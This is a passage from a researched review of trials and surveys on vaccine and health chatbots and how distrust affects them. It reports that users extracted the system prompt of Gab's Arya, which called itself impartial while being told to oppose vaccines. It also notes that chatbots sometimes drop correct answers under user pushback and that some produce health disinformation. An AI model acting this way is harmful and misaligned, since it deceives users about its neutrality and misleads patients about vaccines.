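*A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) recorded what parents did. In the first half of 2024, the researchers recruited parents of girls, mostly aged 12 to 15, from 180 school classes in Shanghai and in urban and rural parts of Anhui Province. They randomly assigned whole classes, because parents in the same class talk to one another. Parents in half of the classes could use a vaccine chatbot for two weeks. The others received "usual care", meaning any existing local promotion of the vaccine. The analysis covered 2,671 parents, and about 19% of each group had dropped out.

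The chatbot ran on GPT-4 and, before answering, looked up information in a database the researchers had built from Chinese health authorities' material. The database covered side effects, common rumours, prices, clinics and how to book. Parents could choose between an "expert" persona, which gave detailed answers with references, and a warmer "nurse" persona.

After two weeks, 7.1% of the parents with access to the chatbot had obtained or booked a vaccination for their daughter, compared with 1.8% of the parents without it. Most of these were bookings, which the parents reported themselves. Vaccination records confirmed that 17 girls in the chatbot group and one in the other group had been vaccinated.

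The difference in consultations was much larger. In the chatbot group, 49.1% of parents said they had consulted a health professional about vaccinating their daughter, compared with 17.6% of the other parents. There was no sign that the chatbot was replacing professionals.

But the comparison group makes it hard to say how much the conversations themselves caused these differences. Every four days, coordinators sent the chatbot group a link to remind them to use the chatbot. The other parents received no extra messages, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the reminders alone may have kept the vaccine on parents' minds. A fairer comparison would have sent the second group a link to an official page just as often. The gap would probably have been smaller then, given how well official pages did in the American trials.

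The setting matters just as much. Families had to pay for the vaccine themselves, about $48 a dose for a Chinese version and $183 for the imported one that protects against nine strains. Many parents preferred the imported vaccine, but it was scarce, and the wait was often six months or more. Parents in this position need to know which vaccine to choose, what it costs and where to find it, and a chatbot with a list of local clinics can help. The same information would be much less useful where schools offer the vaccine free, as in Britain. Cost and scarcity may also explain why many parents consulted a professional but few then booked.

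Parents' attitudes hardly changed by comparison. Before the trial, about 73% were already willing to vaccinate their daughters. In both groups, willingness then fell slightly and confidence in the vaccine's importance, safety and effectiveness rose slightly, with no significant difference between the groups. Only knowledge clearly improved, by 0.7 points on a ten-point test that included spotting rumours. The chatbot, or the reminders, therefore seems mostly to have helped willing parents act.

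The trial is weak evidence about distrust because it didn't measure trust in health authorities, and parents who consult a health worker within two weeks presumably don't expect to be deceived. A chatbot that takes its facts from the national health authorities may suit these parents well, but someone who suspects those authorities could discount everything it says, as they would an official leaflet.

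The researchers plan to take the chatbot to other countries, including Japan, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. Japan would be a harder test because its government stopped actively recommending the HPV vaccine in 2013, after reports of side effects, and didn't resume until 2022. Parents there have had an official reason to hesitate, and a chatbot would have to explain why the government changed its recommendation twice.

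### Five weeks of motivational interviewing in Hong Kong

Most of the chatbots described so far argued for a conclusion. Motivational interviewing, a style of counselling first developed for problem drinkers, instead draws out a person's own reasons for changing. A counsellor might ask how ready someone is to have a vaccine, from 0 to 10. If the answer is 3, the counsellor asks why it isn't 0, so the person has to give a reason in favour. The counsellor acknowledges doubts rather than attacking them, and leaves the decision to the person. If distrustful people resist because they feel pushed, this approach ought to suit them.

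Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant*, tested an online course that included a chatbot, Auricle, with 177 adults in Hong Kong who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. For five weeks, 91 of them took the course, which had one module of about an hour each week. The modules covered the disease, the vaccines, common questions, myths and, in the last week, the Hong Kong government's efforts. Each module included a quiz and a conversation with Auricle. The other 86 adults received weekly WhatsApp messages with links to government pages on similar subjects, and also took quizzes.

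Auricle was much more limited than ChatGPT. It used software to interpret what people typed, but its replies followed a structure the researchers had written in advance. This reduces the risk of invented facts or flattery, but also makes the chatbot less flexible. One participant said it couldn't respond to questions outside its planned subjects, and another said it seemed "stuck in an infinite loop". This is a serious limitation because motivational interviewing depends on responding to what the other person has just said.

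Newer projects try to combine the two designs. Maryland Today's *UMD Researchers Will Use AI to Help Boost HPV Vaccine Confidence* describes a chatbot, funded by a $2.8 million federal grant, that is meant to pair the accuracy of scripted messages with a language model's ability to tailor them. A modern model may also use some of the counselling style without being told to. Sehgal and colleagues' chatbots had no instructions about motivational interviewing, but another AI model the team used as a rater rated the conversations as following it fairly closely.

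Li and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they trusted the Hong Kong government to provide the best possible information about COVID-19 vaccines. By the end of the course, average trust had risen from 41 to 56 in the chatbot group and from 42 to 44 in the comparison group. The groups then differed by 11.5 points (d = 0.54).

This is unusually direct evidence on institutional distrust, although a single question about vaccine information doesn't measure trust in government generally. The result is also fragile, since the plausible range for the difference runs from almost zero to 23 points. The gap had shrunk to 2.4 points three months later and was 4.3 points after six months, and neither figure is distinguishable from chance. The chatbot group's trust was still 8 points higher than at the start, so the course may have had some lasting effect, but the trial was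 too small to establish that.

The researchers' handling of outliers adds to the doubt. They say they removed "the 30% top outliers" before the analysis, but don't make clear whether this means 30% of the participants, 30% of the extreme answers or something else. Removing extreme answers reduces the variation between people, which can make a modest difference look clearer. It could also remove the people who matter most here, since someone with entrenched distrust might well answer 0. The researchers got similar results when they repeated the analysis using only participants with complete data, but this tests the effect of missing answers rather than removed ones.

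It is also unclear whether the chatbot caused the rise in trust. Li and colleagues suggest that the module on the government's efforts may explain it. The chatbot group's course was more elaborate than the web links given to the comparison group, and a research assistant called or messaged the chatbot group to encourage them to continue. People who have spent several hours on a course might also feel obliged to say it helped.

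If the module did raise trust, whether that was good depends on its content. A fair account of how the government checked vaccine safety, including its mistakes, would give people better grounds for trusting the government. An account of only its successes could also raise the trust score, but by using true statements to mislead people.

The trial's main outcome, hesitancy, didn't fall significantly more in the chatbot group than in the comparison group. Readiness to be vaccinated initially rose about 1.4 points more in the chatbot group on an eleven-point scale, but that difference also faded. People can evidently come to trust the government's information more without wanting the vaccination it recommends. In interviews, some participants said they saw little need for another dose now that the worst of the pandemic was over, and one would reconsider only if the virus became more deadly.

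The study counted people as hesitant if they were unvaccinated or had been vaccinated unwillingly, for example because an employer required it. Of the participants, 78% had already had three doses and only five people had had none, so many had complied with a policy they disliked. The experiment by Betsch and Böhm suggests that compulsion can cause resentment, and these participants may have welcomed a counselling style that left the choice to them. But they had more experience of the vaccine, and less to decide, than someone who had refused it throughout.

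### Why the three trials disagree

The trials differed in nearly every respect that could affect the result.

| | US, Canada and Britain | China | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical contact | One conversation of 3 to 5 minutes | One session of about 3 minutes, with access for two weeks | About an hour a week for five weeks |
| Comparison | No message, or official materials | Usual local promotion | Weekly links to government pages |
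| Participants at the start | Intention of 27 out of 100 | 73% willing to vaccinate | 78% already had three doses |
| Clearest gain | Short-term intention | Consultations and bookings | Short-term trust in government information |
| Last measurement | 45 days | Two weeks | Six months |

The Chinese parents had access for two weeks, but the typical parent logged in once, and the median session lasted 2.9 minutes, about as long as Sehgal and colleagues required. Length of contact therefore explains less than it seems to. The two weeks probably mattered because they gave parents time to phone a clinic and coordinators time to remind them. Parents who used the chatbot more than twice were about twice as likely to book, but parents keener to vaccinate would have come back more often anyway.

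Participants in the Hong Kong trial had much longer contact with the chatbot than those in the other two trials, and that trial recorded a change in trust. Trust in an institution may plausibly take longer to shift than an opinion about one vaccine. However, the other two trials didn't look for a change in trust, so we can't compare them to see whether longer contact made the difference.

The choice of comparison probably explains more of the difference in results. Chatbots looked best against no message or usual care, and much less impressive against official text that people had read. Even in Hong Kong, where the comparison group received only links to government pages, the chatbot had no clear benefit on the main outcome. When reading about a successful health chatbot, it helps to check first what the other group received.

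The trials also dealt with different kinds of hesitancy. In China the obstacles were largely price, supply and not knowing how to book, and the chatbot gave practical help. Many of the Western parents worried about side effects or thought the vaccine unnecessary for a child of that age, and either a chatbot or a leaflet could give them relevant facts. In Hong Kong people saw little point in another dose, and better information about safety doesn't change that. Distrust was probably present in all three places, but none of the trials required participants to be distrustful.

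It is harder to judge whether a friendly, conversational style helps. Chinese parents who used the friendly nurse were about twice as likely to book as those who used only the expert, but they had chosen the nurse themselves, so the style may not explain the difference. Sehgal and colleagues assigned styles at random, and their more conversational chatbot did worse in the short term. It also wrote much shorter replies, so it may have done worse because it gave parents less information, not because they disliked its tone.

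### People who refuse vaccines outright

None of these trials recruited only people who refuse vaccines. The parents in Sehgal and colleagues' trial had a low average intention to vaccinate, but their answers varied widely, so the average combines firm refusers with people who were close to agreeing. The October 2025 trial excluded only people already at 75 or above. A gain of 8 points could come entirely from undecided people. It would be useful to know the starting scores of people who moved by more than 30 points, because some might have been refusers with a specific worry that nobody had answered before.

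Results from hesitant people probably overstate what a chatbot would achieve with refusers. People who have already decided against a vaccine have less reason to open a vaccine chatbot or to keep using it once it starts to argue. Some effect is still plausible, because debunking dialogues reduced belief in the claims they addressed even among people who had dismissed earlier corrections, though by less than among others. But those participants only had to change a rating on a screen, while a refusing parent would have to take a child to a clinic.

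Trials that track whether people get vaccinated are difficult to run. *Designing for Adolescent Voice in Health Decisions* (Steenstra, 2025) describes a plan to recruit 875 parent-adolescent pairs, give some of them an animated character to talk to around a clinic visit, and record whether the adolescent received the HPV vaccine within 16 months. The paper covers only 21 pairs, four of them in the comparison group, so it can't show whether the character worked.

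A trial with refusers would need to follow people for at least that long and verify vaccinations from records. It should compare the chatbot with the official page and with a human nurse, ask participants how much they trust a named agency both beforehand and months later, and count everyone who drops out as unchanged. It should also record whether people spoke to a professional, because a parent who still refuses the vaccine but has agreed to discuss it with a nurse has made progress that wouldn't show up in a question about intention.

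## Whether distrustful people trust the chatbot

A chatbot can correct only people who are willing to talk to it, as Bago and Bonnefon pointed out in *Generative AI as a tool for truth* (2024), a commentary on the first debunking experiments. They thought the method could give accurate information to very large numbers of people. But the NZ Herald reports that they also thought it would be hard to coax people with little trust in scientific institutions to use it. Participants in the experiments had signed up for a paid study, while someone who thinks scientists lie has less reason to open a program that scientists built to change people's minds.

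The researchers who ran the experiments also thought it "quite unlikely" that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to a chatbot, according to Axios' *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories* (2024). They suggested offering one to people who search online for terms related to conspiracy theories.

This would be a serious problem for a website that only debunked false claims. It matters less for ChatGPT or Perplexity, which many people already use for other reasons. Joe Riley didn't need to be persuaded to ask about leukaemia, because he was already asking about mortgages and baseball. But an ordinary chatbot isn't instructed to argue with a user like him, and if it does disagree, he can close it or discount what it wrote. A chatbot's effect on distrustful people therefore depends largely on whether they trust it enough to keep listening.

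### A chatbot that shows both sides

Some conspiracy believers seem to like a chatbot that presents their side's views. Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, built one called Infobot, which offered eight headlines about climate change. Four led to articles with mainstream views and four to articles that disputed those views, two by alleging a secret agenda and two by criticising alarmism. Users clicked on headlines to read summaries, and had to read at least four summaries. They didn't type questions, so using Infobot was more like browsing a small news site than talking to ChatGPT.

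Conspiracy believers trusted Infobot more than other people did, though the researchers had predicted the opposite. In the first experiment, with 177 Americans, people with strong conspiracy beliefs of many kinds rated their trust at 5.5 on a seven-point scale, and people with weak ones rated it at 4.4. In the second, 23 people who believed conspiracy theories about climate change rated their trust at 5.5, and 35 who didn't rated it at 4.5. In both experiments, the believers were also keener to use such a chatbot again.

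Dubey and colleagues suggest that believers feel the mainstream media ignore their views, so a source that gives those views equal space seems fair to them. This is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it. No group used a version of the chatbot with only mainstream articles or read the same articles on an ordinary website, so the results can't show whether believers liked the balance or the chatbot. The researchers had also told all participants beforehand that such chatbots present a balanced selection.

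Part of the difference may come from the questionnaires. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, so they would score high on both a conspiracy questionnaire, where agreement always counts as belief, and on trust. One trust question was worded in reverse, asking whether people were suspicious of the chatbot's intentions. It fitted poorly with the other trust questions, and the researchers dropped it from their statistical model.

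Even if the believers trusted Infobot, they may not have paid much attention to what they disagreed with. In the first experiment, they chose mainstream articles about as often as other participants did, but spent less time on three of the four. They spent an average of 13 seconds on one, compared with 30 for other participants. The experiments measured trust in the chatbot and didn't test whether anyone came to believe or trust climate scientists.

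### What equal space costs

Infobot's design has a drawback, since climate scientists aren't evenly divided over whether people are warming the planet. In an interview with Dolan (2026), in *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust*, Shreya Dubey acknowledges that the feature that made the chatbot appealing could "end up legitimising misinformation" if developers used it carelessly.

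Earlier research on journalism supports the concern. In 2013, Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke reported an experiment with news articles about the supposed link between vaccines and autism. People who read an article that presented both sides were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism, and more likely to think that experts disagreed, than people who read that there was no link. The two-sided article changed these beliefs in ordinary readers, who may have had no doubts before. A chatbot that gave anti-vaccine arguments half the space might keep a few distrustful users in the conversation but raise doubts in many others.

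Giving both sides equal space is sometimes accurate, as it would have been for the rival vaccine schedules of 2026. When the evidence strongly favors one side, a chatbot could still describe the unpopular argument fully, concede whatever is true in it, and explain why few specialists accept it. Conspiracy believers might trust such a chatbot less than they trusted Infobot. But the debunking dialogues didn't give the conspiracy theory equal standing, and many participants still changed their minds, so equal space can't be essential for persuading conspiracy believers.

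### When the chatbot seems to belong to the other side

Infobot was new, and participants had no reason to associate it with a political party. Well-known chatbots are losing that advantage. In July 2025, President Trump issued an executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government, and Elon Musk has accused rival models of left-wing bias. Some left-wing activists are urging people to stop using ChatGPT.

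In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested how accusations of bias affect a chatbot's ability to correct people. In December 2025 and January 2026 they recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic misconception, such as the belief that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. Each participant discussed a misconception with ChatGPT for three rounds. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for the view most academic economists hold and not to make up evidence.

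Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw a blank screen. Another quarter read that AI can be biased despite its designers' efforts and isn't a definitive source of truth. The rest read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Half of this last group also read true details of political donations and remarks by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a real photograph of him with a politician from that party.

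Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale. It fell by 0.93 points among people who had read about slanted training data and by 0.86 among those who had also read about Altman, reductions that were 23% and 28% smaller. The share of people who completely abandoned the misconception dropped from 34% to 22% with the stronger message. The general note about bias had no detectable effect.

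Most of the persuasive effect remained, which fits the evidence from Costello and colleagues that these conversations persuade people mainly through facts. But facts may persuade only people who are prepared to consider them. Participants who had read the stronger message wrote more and argued more, as people do with an opponent.

The message also made people less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again, by 0.20 standard deviations. This effect is small, but it is directly relevant to the objection that distrustful people won't use a corrective chatbot. A campaigner who wanted patients to ignore chatbots' answers about vaccines might persuade some of them with just a few true facts about a technology company's owners and business partners.

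The experiment measured belief in economic claims and trust in AI, not trust in institutions. Its participants had only a mild reason to be suspicious, which they had read a minute earlier. Someone who has thought for years that technology companies and drug companies work together might discount a chatbot's corrections much more heavily.

A chatbot can also disappoint people by taking a position they don't expect from its political side. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans discuss a political issue with a chatbot that posed as a supporter of one of the parties and either agreed or disagreed with them. Compared with people who talked to a like-minded supporter of their own party, those who talked to an opponent who agreed with them felt warmer towards the opposing party, and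 those who talked to a fellow supporter who disagreed with them felt cooler towards their own. Participants found these unexpected conversations less satisfying, and most of the effects had disappeared a month later.

Kim and colleagues measured feelings about political parties, which differ from trust in a hospital. Still, the results suggest that a health agency could try having its chatbot openly concede justified complaints, which might lead distrustful users to think a little better of the agency. Those users might also find the conversation uncomfortable and not come back, and one good conversation probably wouldn't have a lasting effect.

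### Whether warnings weaken accurate correction

Governments and companies may want to warn everyone that chatbots can manipulate them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Reed Orchinik and David Rand report that a short warning reduced the influence of persuasive chatbots by 48%, with a plausible range from 37% to 59%. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, a chatbot argued against the participant's position on housing policy or on one of 15 other political questions. (People near the middle of the scale heard an argument for one side at random.) Without a warning, attitudes moved 8.4 points out of 100 toward the chatbot's side.

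Telling participants exactly what the chatbot would argue for didn't clearly protect them further. The warning also had no significant effect on trust in AI in general, which fell by less than one point out of 100. People can apparently be wary in one conversation without coming to distrust chatbots in general.

The same caution could harm a patient if the chatbot's information were correct. The table shows this result alongside those of two experiments in which the chatbot was correcting a belief.

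| Study | Warning | Subject | Change in the chatbot's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchinik and Rand | AI may be instructed to persuade and may present one side | Contested political questions | −46% |
| Costello and colleagues | The chatbot will try to change your mind | Participant's own conspiracy theory | −17%, possibly chance |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | AI can be biased despite efforts to prevent it | Economic misconceptions | None detected |
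| DiGiuseppe and Robison | The training data favours the party you oppose | Economic misconceptions | −23% |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | The same, with details about Altman | Economic misconceptions | −28% |

The general warnings caused little or no detectable drop in the effect of accurate corrections. DiGiuseppe and Robison's figures make it unlikely that their general note reduced the chatbot's effect by more than about a sixth. The experiment by Costello and colleagues was too small to rule out a larger reduction.

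One explanation is that people respond differently to a warning depending on the subject. Housing policy has good arguments on both sides, so someone who learns that the chatbot may be presenting only one side has good reason to be cautious. On a factual question, they can judge whether the evidence counters their reasons for a belief, whatever the chatbot's purpose. Orchinik and Rand also think the effect may differ for factual beliefs such as conspiracy theories, which they didn't test.

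The wording may matter just as much. DiGiuseppe and Robison's general note described bias as an accident that designers try to prevent, whereas Orchinik and Rand's warning mentioned hidden motives and manipulation. A distrustful patient already suspects hidden motives, so they might learn nothing new from that warning, or they might take it as confirmation and more easily dismiss an accurate answer about a vaccine. On present evidence, a plain warning that chatbots can be one-sided is probably worth giving, but telling people that a chatbot serves their opponents is likely to lead them to reject some accurate information.

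### Trust in chatbots, officials and experts

Surveys give some idea of how much people trust chatbots before anyone warns them. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025. Of these, 67% trusted health information from chatbots at least somewhat, but only 18% trusted it very much. People trusted chatbots less than they trusted experts, online search, or friends and family, but more than newspapers and television, and much more than social media.

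These figures probably overstate trust among the whole population. The participants belonged to an online research panel, and 93% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in an Ipsos survey for the BBC in 2026. Regular users were far more likely than others to trust what chatbots told them. Enock and Margetts also point out that people may use a convenient source they trust well enough instead of a better one that is harder to reach. For example, someone who trusts doctors more than ChatGPT may still ask ChatGPT late at night because no doctor is available.

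The British survey had no questions about officials. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about elected representatives in its Global Dialogues, a series of online discussions, each with about 1,000 people from around the world. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports the widely repeated result that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives.

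Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that 58% of participants trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trusted elected officials to do so. These separate percentages imply that at least 30% trusted their chatbot and not officials, but they don't show how many trusted the chatbot more. Another summary by the Collective Intelligence Project puts trust in chatbots at 50%. All the versions agree that more participants trusted chatbots than politicians, but the size of the lead is uncertain.

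Trust in politicians is also a low standard to compare chatbots against. OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) reports that only 40% of people across its member countries have high or moderately high trust in their national government. People trust the police, courts and civil service significantly more.

The Global Dialogues participants trusted only family doctors and public research institutions more than chatbots. *Computer says yes* (Gunz, 2026), an investor's note on the survey, puts trust in family doctors at 87% and in chatbots at 57%. People also distinguish between taking AI's advice and letting it decide. CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* (2026) reports that only 3.7% were willing to let AI make the choice.

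A national average can't show whether the people who distrust institutions are the ones who trust chatbots. The most direct evidence comes from China. Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 people who had recently used both Chinese and foreign AI products. Participants rated how much they trusted the government, particularly on AI, and how much they trusted ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek.

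| Trust in government | Chatbot | Trust in its competence, from 1 to 5 | Emotional trust, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | DeepSeek | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| Low | ChatGPT | 3.38 | 3.11 |
| High | DeepSeek | 3.81 | 3.68 |
| High | ChatGPT | 3.62 | 3.25 |

People who trusted the government less also trusted both chatbots less, the American ChatGPT as well as the Chinese DeepSeek. They showed little preference for DeepSeek, but they didn't treat ChatGPT as an alternative to institutions they disliked either. People with high trust in the government clearly preferred DeepSeek, especially on emotional trust, which covered things like sharing feelings with the chatbot and expecting support from it.

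The survey measured everything at one time, so it can't show that distrust of the government caused the lower trust in chatbots. "Low" trust meant about 2.9 out of 5, which is lukewarm rather than hostile. Many participants were students, and some people in China may hesitate to criticise the government in a survey. The questions about government also mentioned AI policy, which would strengthen the measured link with trust in AI.

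OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* reports that people who trust their government tend to be more positive about its use of AI. In *AI Trust Report 2026*, Laughlin (2026) found that AI was the tenth most distrusted of 198 business categories tracked by the polling company Morning Consult, and that trust was falling while use rose. But people may trust chatbots more than they trust the industry. In the Global Dialogues, 55% trusted chatbots and only about 34% trusted the companies that make them.

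If distrust of institutions usually extends to chatbots, Bago and Bonnefon's objection is stronger than the headlines about politicians suggest. Many distrustful people would also be harder to persuade once they start talking to a chatbot, since debunking dialogues work less well on people with little trust in AI. The Infobot experiments suggest the opposite. Both findings could be right if distrustful people are wary of chatbots in general but warm to one that appears to take their side seriously.

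### Chatbots built for people who distrust mainstream sources

Some companies have built chatbots for this audience. Gab, a social network popular with the American far right, offers one called Arya, and Brighteon offers one called Enoch. Brighteon's founder, Mike Adams, also runs Natural News, a website that has spread false claims about vaccines for years. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Enoch's promoters promise to remove the "pro-pharma bias" from its answers.

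In 2024, users got Arya to reveal its system prompt. The prompt described Arya as unbiased and impartial, but also instructed it to oppose vaccines and to believe that climate change is a scam and that the 2020 presidential election was rigged. By late 2025, according to the New York Times, its instructions called it an unapologetic right-wing, nationalist and Christian model.

Unlike ordinary sycophancy, these instructions should make Arya oppose vaccines whoever is asking, though the result is much the same for a user who already opposes them. The instructions are closer to those in the bunking experiments, but participants in those experiments didn't know the chatbot's instructions. People who choose Arya or Enoch probably know roughly which views to expect, and many will already hold them. The chatbot might therefore be more likely to give them arguments for their beliefs than to change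 those beliefs, and the promise of impartiality makes the arguments look like a neutral machine's findings.

Leaked instructions and examples in news reports can't show how often the chatbots give dangerous medical answers. There appears to be no published independent test of Arya, Enoch and mainstream chatbots on the same health questions. The closest is the November 2025 test of consumer chatbots described earlier, in which Grok produced health disinformation most often. Musk, whose company xAI developed Grok, has promoted it as an alternative to "woke" rivals. But Copilot and Meta AI, which aren't marketed that way, also did badly, so a chatbot's marketing is a poor guide to its safeguards.

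Chatbots like these could make self-selection a bigger problem than Bago and Bonnefon described. They worried that distrustful people would avoid a chatbot that might correct them. Those people can now also choose one whose maker shares their distrust. If they do, they won't count as people who avoid AI, and a survey question about trust in "AI chatbots" in general won't distinguish their trust in Enoch from trust in ChatGPT.

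## What surveys and chat records show about users' trust in doctors and health agencies

Most people who ask a chatbot about their health want something practical, such as a quick answer, and most also see a professional. About a fifth say they turned to AI partly because a doctor or other professional had dismissed or ignored them. Surveys and chat records describe this everyday use, which most of the experiments couldn't, but they are much worse at showing the chatbots' effects.

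### Why people ask chatbots about their health

In early 2026, KFF (2026) polled 1,343 US adults and found that 32% had used AI for physical or mental health information or advice in the past year. Far more had asked a health professional (80%) or used a search engine (68%). The polling company Gallup and West Health, a non-profit concerned with ageing and the cost of care, surveyed 5,660 adults in late 2025. Raynes and Maese report the main results in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, and West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI Before, After, and Sometimes Instead of* (2026) lists all the reasons people gave.

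KFF's percentages in the table show how many of the people who had used AI for health in the past year called each reason a major one. Gallup's show how many of those who had used it in the past 30 days said each reason applied to them.

| Reason for asking AI | KFF | Gallup |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted a quick answer | 65% | 71% |
| Wanted to look things up before seeing a professional, or before deciding whether to | 41% | 59% |
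| Preferred to ask privately (KFF), or felt too embarrassed to ask a person (Gallup) | 36% | 18% |
| Couldn't afford a visit | 19% | 14% |
| Had no regular professional or couldn't get to see one | 18% | 16% |
| Had felt dismissed or ignored by a professional | Not listed | 21% |

Access mattered much more to some groups. Among users under 30, 38% told KFF that a major reason was having no regular health professional or being unable to get an appointment. Among users with household incomes below $40,000, 32% cited cost as a major reason.

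The last row comes closest to institutional distrust, but it records a past experience. After one doctor dismisses a complaint, a patient may expect the same from every doctor or may just want a different one. Neither list of reasons included the suspicion that doctors or health agencies lie, so the surveys can't show how many people turn to a chatbot because of it.

Estimates of how many people use AI for health depend heavily on how the question is worded. Gallup found that 25% of adults had ever used it for this purpose. In May 2026, when KFF asked how often people used AI tools to find health information, about 60% said at least occasionally. That was about double the share in KFF's poll three months earlier, but use is very unlikely to have grown that fast. Someone who has tried AI once could easily answer "occasionally", and some people may count the AI summaries that appear above search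 results. Comparisons that use the same question are more reliable, and they show use growing quickly. KFF reports that 29% of adults used AI for health at least monthly in May 2026, up from 17% in June 2024.

The surveys also found different levels of trust in AI health information, though these questions didn't cover trust in doctors. In KFF's early 2026 poll, 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it at least "a fair amount" to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of people who hadn't. In Gallup's survey, only 33% of recent users trusted the information, 34% distrusted it and the rest did neither. Gallup's neutral option probably explains much of the difference, since many people who trust something "a fair amount" would also accept "neither trust nor distrust".

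### How many people skip a visit

58% of people who had used AI for physical health advice told KFF that they later followed up with a doctor or other professional, compared with 42% of those who had used it for mental health. The others didn't necessarily miss care they needed, because many questions about a vitamin or a mild cold don't require an appointment.

West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* reports that 14% of people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days said that, because of what it told them, they had not seen a professional they "otherwise would have seen" during that time. West Health adds that 84% of recent users still saw a professional.

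Raynes and Maese estimate that the 14% represents 14 million American adults, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. If 25% of adults, or about 66 million people, have ever used AI for health, 14% of them would be about 9 million. The question's page lists 2,407 answers, about 43% of the whole sample, so apparently a broader group than the 25% answered it. That group may have included people who had only read AI summaries in search results. The percentage is therefore safer to quote than the number of people.

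People may also be wrong about what they would otherwise have done, and some of the skipped visits may have been unnecessary. Joe Riley would have answered no, because he kept his appointments but refused the treatment.

Raynes and Maese report that 46% of Americans who have used AI for healthcare information said it had made them more confident when talking to a professional or asking questions, which is the survey's most encouraging figure. Unlike the 14%, this figure isn't limited to people who used AI in the past 30 days. Some people could be counted in both percentages because they skipped one visit and felt better prepared for another. Confidence also differs from trust, since a patient may feel confident because the chatbot explained the doctor's advice or because it supplied arguments against it.

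### Vaccine myths among frequent users

People who often use AI for health are more likely to believe some false claims about vaccines. In May 2026, KFF asked 2,480 adults about four such claims, including that researchers have proved the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism. Overall, 26% thought the autism claim was definitely or probably true, including 4% who said "definitely". The table shows how the share differed between groups. The figures for trusted professionals come from KFF's *People Without a Trusted Health Care Provider Are More Likely to Endorse* (2026).

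| Comparison | Share who believe or lean towards believing the MMR claim |
|---|---|
| Use AI for health at least weekly / never | 35% / 20% |
| Use social media for health at least weekly / never | 37% / 16% |
| Have no health professional they trust / have one | 39% / 24% |

The gap is 15 points for AI and 21 for social media. Weekly AI users were also more likely to believe false claims about the danger of measles vaccines and about mRNA vaccines changing people's DNA. KFF did not report this link for the fourth claim, that COVID-19 vaccines have killed more people than the virus.

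All these answers measure belief in particular claims. Only the question about a trusted professional comes close to measuring trust in medicine, and it mixes distrust with lack of access. Of the people without a trusted professional, 36% had no health insurance, compared with 7% of the others. Some people in the first group may never have had a regular doctor.

KFF found that the links between these habits and belief in the myths remained after it adjusted for age, race and ethnicity, education and party. Its news release also lists insurance. Neither lists income or use of the other source. The second omission matters because some people use both AI and social media for health advice. If myths spread mainly on social media, weekly AI users could seem misinformed because many of them also spend a lot of time there. KFF also doesn't give the size of the gap after these adjustments, so the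 adjusted gap may be considerably smaller than 15 points.

### What could explain the link

Chatbots might be spreading the myths. They sometimes drop a correct answer when a user objects, but they did relatively well on vaccines in the test by Tiller and colleagues. A chatbot is probably more likely to agree with a myth that the user brings up than to introduce one.

Alternatively, people who already doubt vaccines might choose chatbots. Hesitant people tend to search for more information, and a parent who expects a lecture from the paediatrician may prefer to ask in private. Huang and colleagues found that people who distrusted the government also tended to distrust chatbots. But doubting the MMR vaccine isn't the same as distrusting the government, and someone can use a source often without trusting it much.

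A third factor could also cause both the doubts and the chatbot use. KFF accounted for age. Income is probably a weaker explanation for AI than for social media, since roughly three in ten people at every income level used AI for health at least monthly. Lack of access to care is more plausible. Among people without a trusted professional, 46% believed that COVID-19 vaccines killed more people than the virus, compared with 24% of people with one. If lack of access were the main explanation, weekly AI users should also have been unusually likely to believe this, but KFF reported no such difference. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because a real difference could have been too small for the poll to detect.

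The national trend doesn't show whether using AI for health increases belief in the MMR claim. Weekly use rose from 13% to 20% of adults between June 2024 and May 2026, while belief in the claim stayed between 24% and 26%. Even if weekly use caused the entire 15-point gap, an extra 7% of adults using AI weekly would raise belief in the whole population by only about one point, too little to detect in a poll with a three-point margin of error.

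To tell these explanations apart, researchers could recruit people who have never asked a chatbot about health and record their beliefs, trust in their doctor, income, access to care and use of social media. They could then question them again over a year or two. If the people who took up chatbots were already more likely to believe the myths at the start, doubt probably came first. If their belief rose after they took up chatbots, and rose more than it did among similar people who hadn't, the chatbots would be a likelier cause.

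A randomised trial would be better still. Researchers could encourage a random half of the participants to take their health questions to a chatbot for six months, then compare the two groups' beliefs and their trust in a named health agency. Some participants might also agree to share their chat records, which would show whether the user or the chatbot first mentioned a myth and what the chatbot wrote about it.

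### When the chatbot agrees or disagrees with the doctor

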